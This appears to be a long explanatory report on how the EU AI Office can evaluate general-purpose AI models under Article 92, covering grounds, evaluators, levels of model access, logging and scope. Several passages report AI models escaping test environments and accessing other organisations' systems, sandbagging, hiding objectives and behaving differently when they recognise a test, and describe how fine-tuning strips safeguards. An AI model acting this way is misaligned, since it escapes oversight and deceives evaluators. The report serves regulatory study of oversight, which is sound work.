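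The defect would not necessarily invalidate the request. All four questions concern the security of one model, so a judge might infer the purpose from them. That would be much harder with forty questions ranging from copyright to energy use. The Office could remedy the defect by sending a corrected request, but the 20 working days would start again. A company that received the defective version could ask for clarification in writing and prepare its answer in the meantime, which would be safer than staying silent and relying on the defect to defeat a fine.

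## Evaluations: when the AI Office may test a model and who does the testing

A provider's written answer contains only what the provider knows and has written down. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test the model, and it decides what to test and who does the testing.

An AI Office evaluation is separate from the provider's own tests and from tests by outside evaluators, whom signatories to the Code of Practice choose themselves. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test leading models, often before release, by agreement with the company, which can limit what they see or end the arrangement. A provider that refuses the AI Office access under Article 92 risks a fine.

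The Office can run some tests without Article 92. Nothing in the Act stops its staff from opening an account and testing a chatbot as any customer could, subject to the provider's terms of service. Article 92 matters when the Office wants something a customer cannot get, such as a version of the model without its safety filters.

### The two grounds

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists the two grounds for an evaluation. Under Article 92(1)(a), the Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Under Article 92(1)(b), it may investigate systemic risks at Union level. These are the compliance ground and the risk ground in the table.

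| | Compliance ground | Risk ground |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any general-purpose model | Only models with systemic risk |
| Earlier request under Article 91 | Required | Not required |
| What the Office must be able to explain | Why the information it has is not enough to judge compliance | Which systemic risk it is investigating |
| Qualified alert | Not required | Not required, though the Act names it as the typical trigger |
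| Consulting the Board | Required | Required |

On the compliance ground, the AI Office escalates to an evaluation when the provider's answers are insufficient, but on the risk ground it could order one without first sending the provider any questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes only the first case.

The compliance ground refers only to information gathered under Article 91. A model report that a signatory sends under the Code does not count, because the Office did not request it. If the Office finds the report insufficient, it should send a request before it orders a test. Article 92 does not oblige it to send a second request.

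The word "insufficient" is harder to interpret. The natural reading is insufficient for judging compliance, so a provider could answer every question and the Office could still be unable to decide whether it complies. Suppose a company reports that its filters block 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. Its records can prove that it ran the test, but not how the filters handle prompts it never tried. The company would object that no document can prove a safeguard works, so on this reading the condition would rule out almost no evaluations.

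A court would probably take a middle position and expect the Office to identify a question that the documents left open. Article 92(4) supports this because a request for access must state its "purpose and reasons", whereas an Article 91 request only has to state its purpose.

As with requests for information, the European Commission can evaluate a model without a suspected breach or formal proceedings. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards, but does not have to.

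The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board only gives an opinion and has no veto. The Act does not set a deadline for the opinion or specify how the Office must ask for it. National governments may learn of a planned test through their representatives on the Board. The French representative, for example, could hear in advance about an evaluation of a Mistral model.

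The consultation requirement also gives providers a possible argument in court, because EU judges can annul a measure adopted in breach of an essential procedural requirement. In *Roquette Frères* (138/79, 1980), the Court of Justice annulled a regulation because the Council had not waited for the European Parliament's opinion. The Board has far less constitutional weight than a parliament, but a provider challenging an evaluation would probably cite the case if the Office had not consulted the Board.

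### Qualified alerts

Only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it may do so only if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that the model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. An alert can therefore concern a model that the Commission has not yet classified.

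*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how the panel prepares an alert. Members can start preparing one on their own initiative. If at least three members ask, the chair can arrange a hearing with outsiders to gather evidence. If the panel wants the Commission to request documents from the provider, at least a third of the members (20 of the current 60) must authorise this.

Issuing the alert requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes. Only the rapporteur (the member leading the task) and the contributors may see documents that the Commission obtained at the panel's request, so most voting members might have to rely on a colleague's account of that evidence.

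An alert must name a contact point at the provider and describe the facts and the panel's reasons, according to Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If the Office needs more details from the panel, the two weeks start when it receives them.

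The Office can also close the alert without acting. The rules on closing an alert do not require it to give reasons, although it must do so when it refuses to request documents for the panel. If it decides to act, it informs the Board, and a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures. Informing the Board is enough for a request for information, but the Office should still consult the Board before an evaluation, since Article 92 makes no exception for alerts.

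Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, during the year before its full enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel that issues them until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

No qualified alert was publicly known by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions neither an alert nor an evaluation under Article 92. An alert may still have been issued, because alerts are not on the list of panel documents that the secretariat must publish.

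The panel has helped in other ways. It contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, and in November it began to scope its work on evaluations. An alert about those breaches would have added little because the Office already knew about some of them from the companies' reports and the press. Alerts are more useful when the panel notices something the Office has missed, or when members want to force a decision within two weeks.

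### Who does the testing

The AI Office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The implementing regulation of July 2026 provides three ways to appoint them:

- The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest and use it to build a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without a further selection.
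- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can hire experts through public procurement.

Appointing panel members is likely to be the quickest option. A member who pressed for an alert could then test the model. The Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect the member's impartiality in their current panel work and, if so, give that work to someone else. The panel's rules do not expressly address whether a member who has already formed a view of the model can test it impartially.

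When the Commission assesses whether an expert is independent of providers, it must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources. It must also consider contracts over at least the previous 12 months, both with the company whose model is being tested and with any other provider. Contracts with other providers matter because an expert who works for Google, for example, might have a reason to be harsh on OpenAI. Earlier evaluations for the Commission are another factor, which is odd because such experience is otherwise an advantage.

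The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. The expert must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment. During their term, panel members also may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

The Commission must also check that experts have adequate information security. These rules protect the provider's secrets and do not expressly require a sealed test environment, although models have escaped during testing. Tabu's *Comisia Europeană intervine după incidentele cu inteligența artificială* reports that versions of Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular. The Commission could sensibly make secure containment a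 selection criterion in its calls for experts.

A provider can object to an expert by submitting reasoned observations, but it cannot veto the appointment. The regulation does not provide for a pause in testing while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, or if a material change casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. A contract that predates the appointment but is discovered later is arguably not a change, so the provider might have to meet the stricter "manifestly and unequivocally" standard.

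Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives the Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a formal role in evaluations. The European Commission still listed him as a member of the scientific panel on 5 November 2026. If he holds both positions, he advises the Office and has a vote on whether the panel sends it an alert.

### The testing contracts

The AI Office also pays contractors to develop tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9,080,000, split into six lots. Five of the lots each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks.

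*artificial intelligence act*, AuftragSelect's copy of the tender, describes the contractors' work. They run workshops with the Office to model how each kind of harm could happen and to set thresholds for concern, then build evaluation tools that remain private to the Commission. Privacy matters because a developer that has seen the tests can, deliberately or not, train its model to do well on them.

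The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium for the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will produce threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. Contractors can do much of this work without Article 92 by using publicly available models. If the Commission wanted the consortium to test a model under Article 92, the implementing regulation would require it to assess the consortium's independence from providers.

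### Whether there are enough independent evaluators

Evaluators usually gain experience testing the most advanced models by working with the companies that make them, because those companies control access to unreleased versions and to models without safeguards. An evaluator with no recent ties to any provider may therefore never have done this kind of testing.

The 12-month rule could apply to many people who have worked with providers. It refers to contractual relationships and does not mention payment, so read literally it covers a non-profit that signed an access agreement and took no money. Free computing credits could count as shared resources. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, founded Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI in 2025 on tests for deceptive behaviour in models. The Commission would have to weigh this link if it wanted Apollo to test an OpenAI model soon afterwards.

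Nationality requirements further narrow the choice of panel members. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small member state could supply an expert in advanced AI and argued that the panel needed people who had tested models from outside the companies. Zenner wanted the Commission to use an exception that lets it leave a country out if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise.

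The Commission appointed at least one expert from each of the 27 member states. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), which allows up to 12 members from elsewhere. The Commission appointed 11, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. The panel therefore has some of the experience Zenner called for, although most members are academics.

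Other governments are competing for the same evaluators. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced a contract for an outside partner to work with AISI on evaluations. In a separate notice, DSIT told suppliers that it was considering buying £19.5 million of frontier model evaluations and related research. That is more than twice the value of the EU tender, though the two may not cover the same period or work.

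The shortage is probably uneven. Universities and public laboratories employ many biologists and chemists who have never worked for an AI company and can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is dangerous. Far fewer people know how to test whether an autonomous model will try to escape its environment, and many of them learned by working with a provider. For those tests, the Commission will probably have to accept evaluators with some ties to providers and manage those ties, for example by pairing an experienced evaluator with an academic who has no such ties.

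### A full answer and a vague one

Suppose the Office asks the provider of a model with systemic risk about the model's offensive cyber capabilities. The provider replies that, with safeguards off, the model broke into a simulated power grid in 30% of attempts. It attaches complete logs, explains its filters and says it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The compliance ground is doubtful here. If the logs let the Office judge whether the company managed the risk properly, the information is sufficient, however alarming it is. The Office could say that it still does not know whether the filters work against a skilled attacker, but the risk ground is simpler. The model is already in the class that ground covers, and the company's answer describes a risk worth investigating. The Office can consult the Board and request access without waiting for an alert.

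If the provider of a model outside the systemic-risk class gave the same answer, the Office could not rely on the risk ground until the Commission designated the model. The provider's own results would be strong evidence for designation. Before designation, the Office would have to show that the information was insufficient.

A provider might reply only that it "applies industry-leading safeguards and tests its models regularly". The compliance ground was written for this situation, and it applies whether or not the model carries systemic risk. The provider may object that the Office's question was too vague to get a better answer. A precise follow-up would remove that defence, and the Office has already been willing to ask again. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further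 questions while it was still analysing their first replies.

A vague answer may also be honest. Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. In that case, a third letter would achieve little, and a test could reveal more than the company knows.

A test can show whether the safeguards hold under attack, but not whether the provider reported an incident on time or how many employees can copy the weights. If the vague answers concern matters like these, the Office's remedy is to ask again or to pursue a fine for incomplete information.

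## What access to a model can include, and what each level shows

Once the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation, Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API gives an outsider roughly what paying developers already have. The Act does not explain what the "further" means are. Its only example is source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves.

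Article 2 of the implementing regulation sets out the details of model access. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply. ECO reported that when Commissioner Virkkunen described the enforcement work to journalists in Lisbon that November, she mentioned requests for information but no access decision. For now, the regulation's text is the best guide to what the Commission could demand.

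### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 2, the European Commission must specify in its access decision the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and set a time limit. The access may include:

- APIs
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which presumably means the interfaces and model versions that only staff use
- source code, the programs that people wrote to train and run the model
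- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model, meaning the servers and software it runs on
- inspecting and modifying the "system state" during interaction with the model, another undefined term, which would naturally cover the intermediate values a model computes while it works out an answer

Access may also extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees. If five engineers can run a version of the model that never refuses a request, the Commission may ask for that version. Under the regulation, access is "not limited to" what employees have, so a provider could not avoid a demand by restricting its own staff.

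The provider must also keep the access free of technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Ordinary accounts have many such constraints. Providers limit how many questions a customer can send per minute, and their terms of service usually forbid trying to extract weapons instructions, which evaluators of weapons risks have to do. Automated systems may close the account of anyone who tries. Under Article 2, the provider would have to exempt the evaluators. Filters that block dangerous answers are a harder case, because they impede tests of what the model can do but are what evaluators need to examine when they test the safeguards.

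These demands can require engineering work, such as building a separate interface for the evaluators. A company could argue that it need not create anything new, as it might in response to a request for information. That argument is weaker for model access, since opening a model to outsiders always requires some work.

It is unclear whether the Act allows demands for access to hosting infrastructure. An implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the law it implements, and Article 92(3) refers to access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Servers are less clearly part of the model than its weights are. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, pointed out that many providers run their models on third-party clouds rather than their own servers. An open-weight model may also run on thousands of machines that its developer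 does not know about. BSA wanted the regulation to cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls.

The final text contains no such limit, but a provider can hardly give access to what it does not control. This matters little for an open-weight model, because the AI Office can download the weights and run them on its own machines. For a closed model on a rented cloud, the provider can share its own administrator rights but not those of the cloud company. Hosting access also does not give the Commission a power of search, because it can examine only what its decision names.

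### How the draft became the final text

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The table compares the final text with the draft wording in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and the summary in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
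|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | No express test | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | "All levels of access granted to employees" | The same, and access is not limited to it |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Timing | Timely and effective | Without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision |

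The rule against constraints and a rule on speed, which lets the Commission set minimum technical requirements, seem to have been added later, since neither appears in these accounts of the draft or in the industry's detailed objections to it.

Industry wanted a much narrower list. BSA asked the Commission to delete source code, weights and employee-level access, and to replace the right to "modify" the system state with a right to "inspect" it, because officials might otherwise alter a model that customers were using. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that APIs should be the preferred route and that the Commission should demand access to a model only as a last resort. According to PPC Land, the Dutch business association AI & Partners complained that the standard of employee-level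 access would vary from one provider to the next, and that a provider had no way to contest the terms of access before complying.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad list. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argued that naming weights and infrastructure would limit long legal battles over what the Act allows. He also wanted the text to state that evaluators can access the model both with and without its safety measures, and he asked for longer evaluation periods for more complex and riskier models.

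The Commission kept every item that BSA wanted to delete. Its main concession was to link access to its purpose. AI & Partners had proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", but the Commission chose the looser word "appropriate". Another paragraph does refer to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation. The Commission did not adopt BSA's proposal to require a structured dialogue before an access decision. It also did not add the explicit right to a version without safety measures that Uuk wanted, but the employee clause covers such a version if the provider's staff can use it.

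The Commission can address BSA's concern about altering a live model by specifying that the evaluation use a separate copy, since changes to that copy would not affect customers. The regulation does not require a separate copy, so a provider should ask for one.

### Switching off the logs

Providers normally record what users send to a model. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

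The purpose is to keep the tests secret, including the private ones that the Commission's contractors build. A company that could read the evaluators' questions might adjust the model during the evaluation.

CCIA Europe objected to switching off logs because security teams need them to detect intruders, and Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Switching them off might also breach rules that data protection or financial authorities enforce. BSA was concerned that, without logs, a company could not check that evaluators had used its weights or source code only for the stated purpose. BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on, and CCIA Europe proposed controlled testing environments that keep logging on.

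The condition "to the extent necessary" leaves room for a compromise. A provider could record who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, without recording the questions and answers. The right balance depends on the kind of access. When evaluators use only an API, the questions are the sensitive part, and nobody can ordinarily steal the weights through the connection. When they can reach the weights, a record of large data transfers is the main protection against theft and reveals almost nothing about the tests, so the Commission would find it much harder to justify switching off that record.

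Logs also help catch a model that tries to break out of its test environment, as several did in 2026. If the provider stops monitoring for this, the evaluators have to do it themselves.

### What evaluators can establish at each level

Researchers sort access by how much of a model's workings an evaluator can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that black-box access, which means asking a model questions and reading its answers, cannot support a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses that paper's division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, outside-the-box access, for material such as training data and source code.

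| Level | What evaluators get | What they can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | The released product | How the product answers ordinary users | What the model could do if its filters failed |
| Black-box | Questions and answers on a version set up for testing, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities that the model displays, and how well the filters work | Abilities that the model withholds or that no question brought out |
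| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely a specific rare answer is, and some clues to how the model reached an answer | How the model would behave after someone altered it |
| White-box | All internal values, and the ability to train the model further | What the model can do once someone strips out its safeguards | How the company trained and tested it |
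| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs and internal test results | Whether the company's account of its training and testing holds up | How the model behaves, which still takes a test |

Sources define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues treat a version without refusals as a possible part of black-box access and further training as white-box access, whereas the list in *Frontier AI Auditing* classes both as "outside-the-box" access. A decision that demanded only "white-box access" would lead to disputes about what the term means, which is a good reason for Article 2 to require the Commission to name the means and components.

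Charnock and colleagues explain that a customer account is a poor basis for an evaluation because filters conceal what the model can do and rate limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. Black-box access can solve both problems. Evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing, and then repeat the questions on the released version. Suppose the helpful-only version gives usable help with a cyberattack in 40 of 100 attempts and the released version does so in 2. This would show that the model can help with cyberattacks and that its safeguards block most, but not all, of that help. If the Office tested only the released version, the model would seem fairly harmless, and the Office would not know how much of that depended on the filters.

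Access to the model's written reasoning can also show whether a model failed a task or chose not to complete it. Uuk cites the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by the non-profit METR, which acknowledged that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", that is, to the model deliberately performing below its ability. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret its results. Uuk uses the case to support access to weights, but he identifies the model's internal reasoning as the missing information. A provider can supply the written part of that reasoning through an API, so the example supports fuller black-box access more directly than access to weights.

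Grey-box access lets an evaluator read the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, which helps with dangerous answers so rare that questions alone are likely to miss them. If a model gives a particular answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks ten times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance. Such rare failures can still matter when millions of people use the product. However, the evaluator can check only the answers they have thought of in advance, and a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in countless ways.

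The probabilities also reveal commercial secrets, so even grey-box access can harm the provider. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between levels of access. The researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then looked for anything suspicious without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which had only an API, did not. The experiment covered one model and a handful of people, so it cannot show how often audits through an API alone fail. The weights alone might not have been enough either, since the successful teams also had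 the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) tested whether deeper access exposes a model that hides its abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that read the models' internal values looked more promising but were also unreliable. Further training recovered hidden abilities best, and one correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterward does not prove that a model was hiding anything.

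Further training also shows how easily someone could undo a company's safety work. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. They compared five kinds of attack that use only prompts with six that alter a model's weights or internal values. Sixteen steps of further training undid leading removal methods. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, so an evaluator who tests only the published version underestimates the danger. For a closed model, this matters if someone steals the weights.

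In all three experiments, researchers built or chose the models for the experiment. The results show that black-box tests can miss things and that deeper methods can find some of them, but they do not show that models on the EU market are concealing abilities from evaluators.

The right to modify the system state has a similar use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed internal patterns linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested, and the model behaved worse in some tests. An evaluator who could only read those patterns, as BSA preferred, would know that the model suspected a test but could not easily tell whether this changed its behaviour.

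Outside evaluators rarely get this much access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, though American and British government testers have had deeper access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU also relied on developers' voluntary cooperation until its powers took effect. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one model, while talks with Anthropic over another, Claude Mythos, were moving more slowly.

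### Why source code says little about a trained model

An inspector can learn what ordinary software does by reading its source code, for example by finding the line in a tax calculator that sets the rate. People write the code that trains a large AI model, but they don't write the model's behaviour, which results from training. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model predicts its data well and scores highly on the tasks it practises. The model's knowledge, including any knowledge of nerve agents, is stored in those parameters.

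Size gives some idea of how much a model's code leaves out. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, while the code that runs it may fit in a few megabytes. A company could also use the same code to run one model trained on medical textbooks and another trained on malware, and an official who read only the code could not tell the models apart.

Access to source code can help officials answer some questions, although BSA told the Commission that it would add no value. Training code shows which data the company filtered out and what it rewarded the model for, and it can help officials check a declared compute figure. The code that serves the model to customers shows which filters apply and when.

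That serving code could also contain a rule for cheating on tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. An AI provider could in principle do something similar by sending the Commission's questions to a safer model than the one its customers use. An official who read the serving code could find such a rule, provided the company handed over the code it was actually running. But if the model had learned during training to recognise tests and behave better in them, reading the serving code would not reveal it.

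### The least intrusive access that answers the question

The European Commission refers to proportionality in the implementing regulation's opening recital. In *Fedesa* (C-331/88, 1990), a dispute over a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice held that authorities with a choice between several appropriate measures must take the least onerous. A provider will argue that the Commission must therefore accept API access unless it can explain why that is not enough.

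The argument is strong for model weights. BSA warns that they are valuable targets for foreign states and criminals, and cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 ways to attack them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train it for other purposes. BSA also worries that a government with weaker legal safeguards could make the same demand and cite the EU as a precedent. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

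A less intrusive test can replace deeper access only if it answers the same question. If a model may behave differently when tested, its good behaviour through an API is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Bad results are not open to the same doubt. An evaluator who sees the model break into a simulated power grid knows it can do so, and examining its internal computations would not make that more certain. Deeper access is therefore most valuable when the shallower test finds no dangerous behaviour.

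The evaluators could therefore start with an API to both the released and the helpful-only version, including the written reasoning. If the model shows the dangerous ability, they need no deeper access. If it does not, they would ask for more only if they had some reason to distrust the result. The model might write in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, or it might score below a smaller model from the same company. A second decision would take time and reveal to the provider what the evaluators suspect. The Commission could reduce the delay by setting out both stages, and the conditions for moving to the second, in one decision.

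The level of access should also depend on how severe the possible harm is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for the external evaluators that signatories to the Code of Practice must use. They consider black-box access with little accompanying information suitable for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step-change or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Their scale does not bind the Commission, but it would be a reasonable outside standard for a court judging a demand under Article 92.

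Much of the dispute over weights confuses how much evaluators can do with a model with who holds a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues describe APIs through which evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. BSA itself recommends controlled API access, joint testing or secure computing environments that keep the weights in the company's custody. The Code of Practice already accepts arrangements of this kind for external evaluators. If the Commission specified an arrangement that allowed further training, it could run the tests that worked best in the sandbagging experiment without taking a copy of the weights.

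Letting evaluators use employees' tools on the company's premises also avoids moving the weights. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term "embedded evaluations" usually means that evaluators work inside the developer.

If the weights stay with the company, evaluators must trust it to connect them to the right model. They can partly check this by sending the same questions to the public product and comparing the answers, though random variation and the product's filters will cause some differences. Giving evaluators a copy of the weights does not remove the problem, because the company could hand over the wrong ones.

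### How speed can decide what an evaluation finds

Even with the right kind of access, an evaluation can fail because the access is too slow. Article 2 lets the Commission set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much text it produces per second across all the evaluators' sessions). These determine how many tests the evaluators can finish.

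Suppose the AI Office wants to test a model on 2,000 tasks. It runs each task ten times, because the same model can fail once and succeed the next time. Each attempt at a long task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, produces 200,000 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write. The total is:

2,000 tasks × 10 attempts × 200,000 tokens = 4 billion tokens

| Throughput | Time needed, running day and night |
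|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens per second | 400,000 seconds, or about 5 days |
| 500 tokens per second | 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days |

To finish within the Code of Practice's 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, the evaluators would need more than 1,650 tokens per second without interruption. In practice they would need a higher rate, because tests crash and someone has to fix and rerun them.

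Throughput depends mainly on how many attempts can run at once. If the model writes 50 tokens per second in each session, one attempt takes about 67 minutes. A total rate of 10,000 tokens per second then allows 200 simultaneous sessions, while 500 allows only ten. If a decision required quick responses but did not mention throughput, the evaluators could be limited to ten sessions and have to wait three months.

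Evaluators who are short of time can make fewer attempts at each task, but they will then miss more of what the model can do. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and a single attempt has a 10% chance. With one attempt per task, the evaluators could finish in about nine days at the slower speed, but they would report many tasks as beyond the model when it can complete them.

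The burden of a test can be estimated in advance, which helps in answering a provider that objects that it needs its chips for customers. At €20 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost a customer €80,000, a small sum for a company that has spent tens of millions of euros on training. The Commission would have a good case that a rate of 500 tokens per second materially impedes the evaluation, especially as the company may have replaced the model by the time a 93-day test ends. Its case would be stronger still if its decision specified the rate it needs.

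## Which models and companies the powers reach

An access decision binds a company only if the Act covers both the company and the model. That depends on whether the model is general-purpose, whether the provider has placed it on the EU market, and whether an exemption applies. These questions are easy to answer for a chatbot on sale in the EU, but much harder for a model that a company has built and not yet sold. Such models became an urgent problem in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

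### The three tests

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The law's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 100 times higher. The Commission's criterion is only indicative, so a model above it can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a model below it can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

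How dangerous a model is does not affect whether it counts as general-purpose. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is powerful but does one kind of task, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives it as an example of a model that is not general-purpose. The AI Office therefore could not use Article 92 to evaluate a specialised model for biological design, though it could evaluate a chatbot that gave much weaker advice on the same subject.

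Most of the duties in Chapter V also apply only once the provider has placed the model on the market, although the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise earlier. Under Article 3(10), the provider must supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, but supplying it through a free chatbot can still qualify.

The exemptions mostly concern research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

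Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Because of the word "exclusively", a model that a company sells to both the public and a defence ministry stays within the Act. The exclusion refers to systems, not models, so it is less clear whether it covers a model built for a ministry alone. The company could rely on another part of Article 2(3), which keeps the Act from affecting member states' responsibility for national security. A model that only the American military uses would normally fall outside the Act anyway because it would not be on the EU market.

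### Companies outside the EU

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market regardless of where they are established, so the Act can apply to a developer with no European office.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market and, on a reasoned request, give the AI Office the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The Office can deal with the representative in addition to or instead of the provider.

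The representative must end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, and must immediately tell the Office why. This could alert the Office to a problem the provider would rather keep quiet. However, a representative can hand over only what the provider has given it. A small firm in Dublin may have an American model's documentation but will not have its weights, so the Office would still depend on the developer for any test that goes beyond the public product.

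### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. According to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and METR found in 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Google used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of Gemini. If the Act covered only released models, the Office would usually be examining an older generation than the one the company was using internally.

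The text of the Act gives companies a good argument that it does not cover internal models. Article 2(1)(a) applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, which includes supplying them for the provider's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the Article mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

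Pistillo describes two ways to bring internal models within the Act. The first is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

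He finds an argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive. The recital states that when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A company normally has to build a model into a system with an interface, tools and permissions to get useful work out of it. An internal coding agent could therefore bring its underlying model under Chapter V, even if no customer ever uses the agent or the model.

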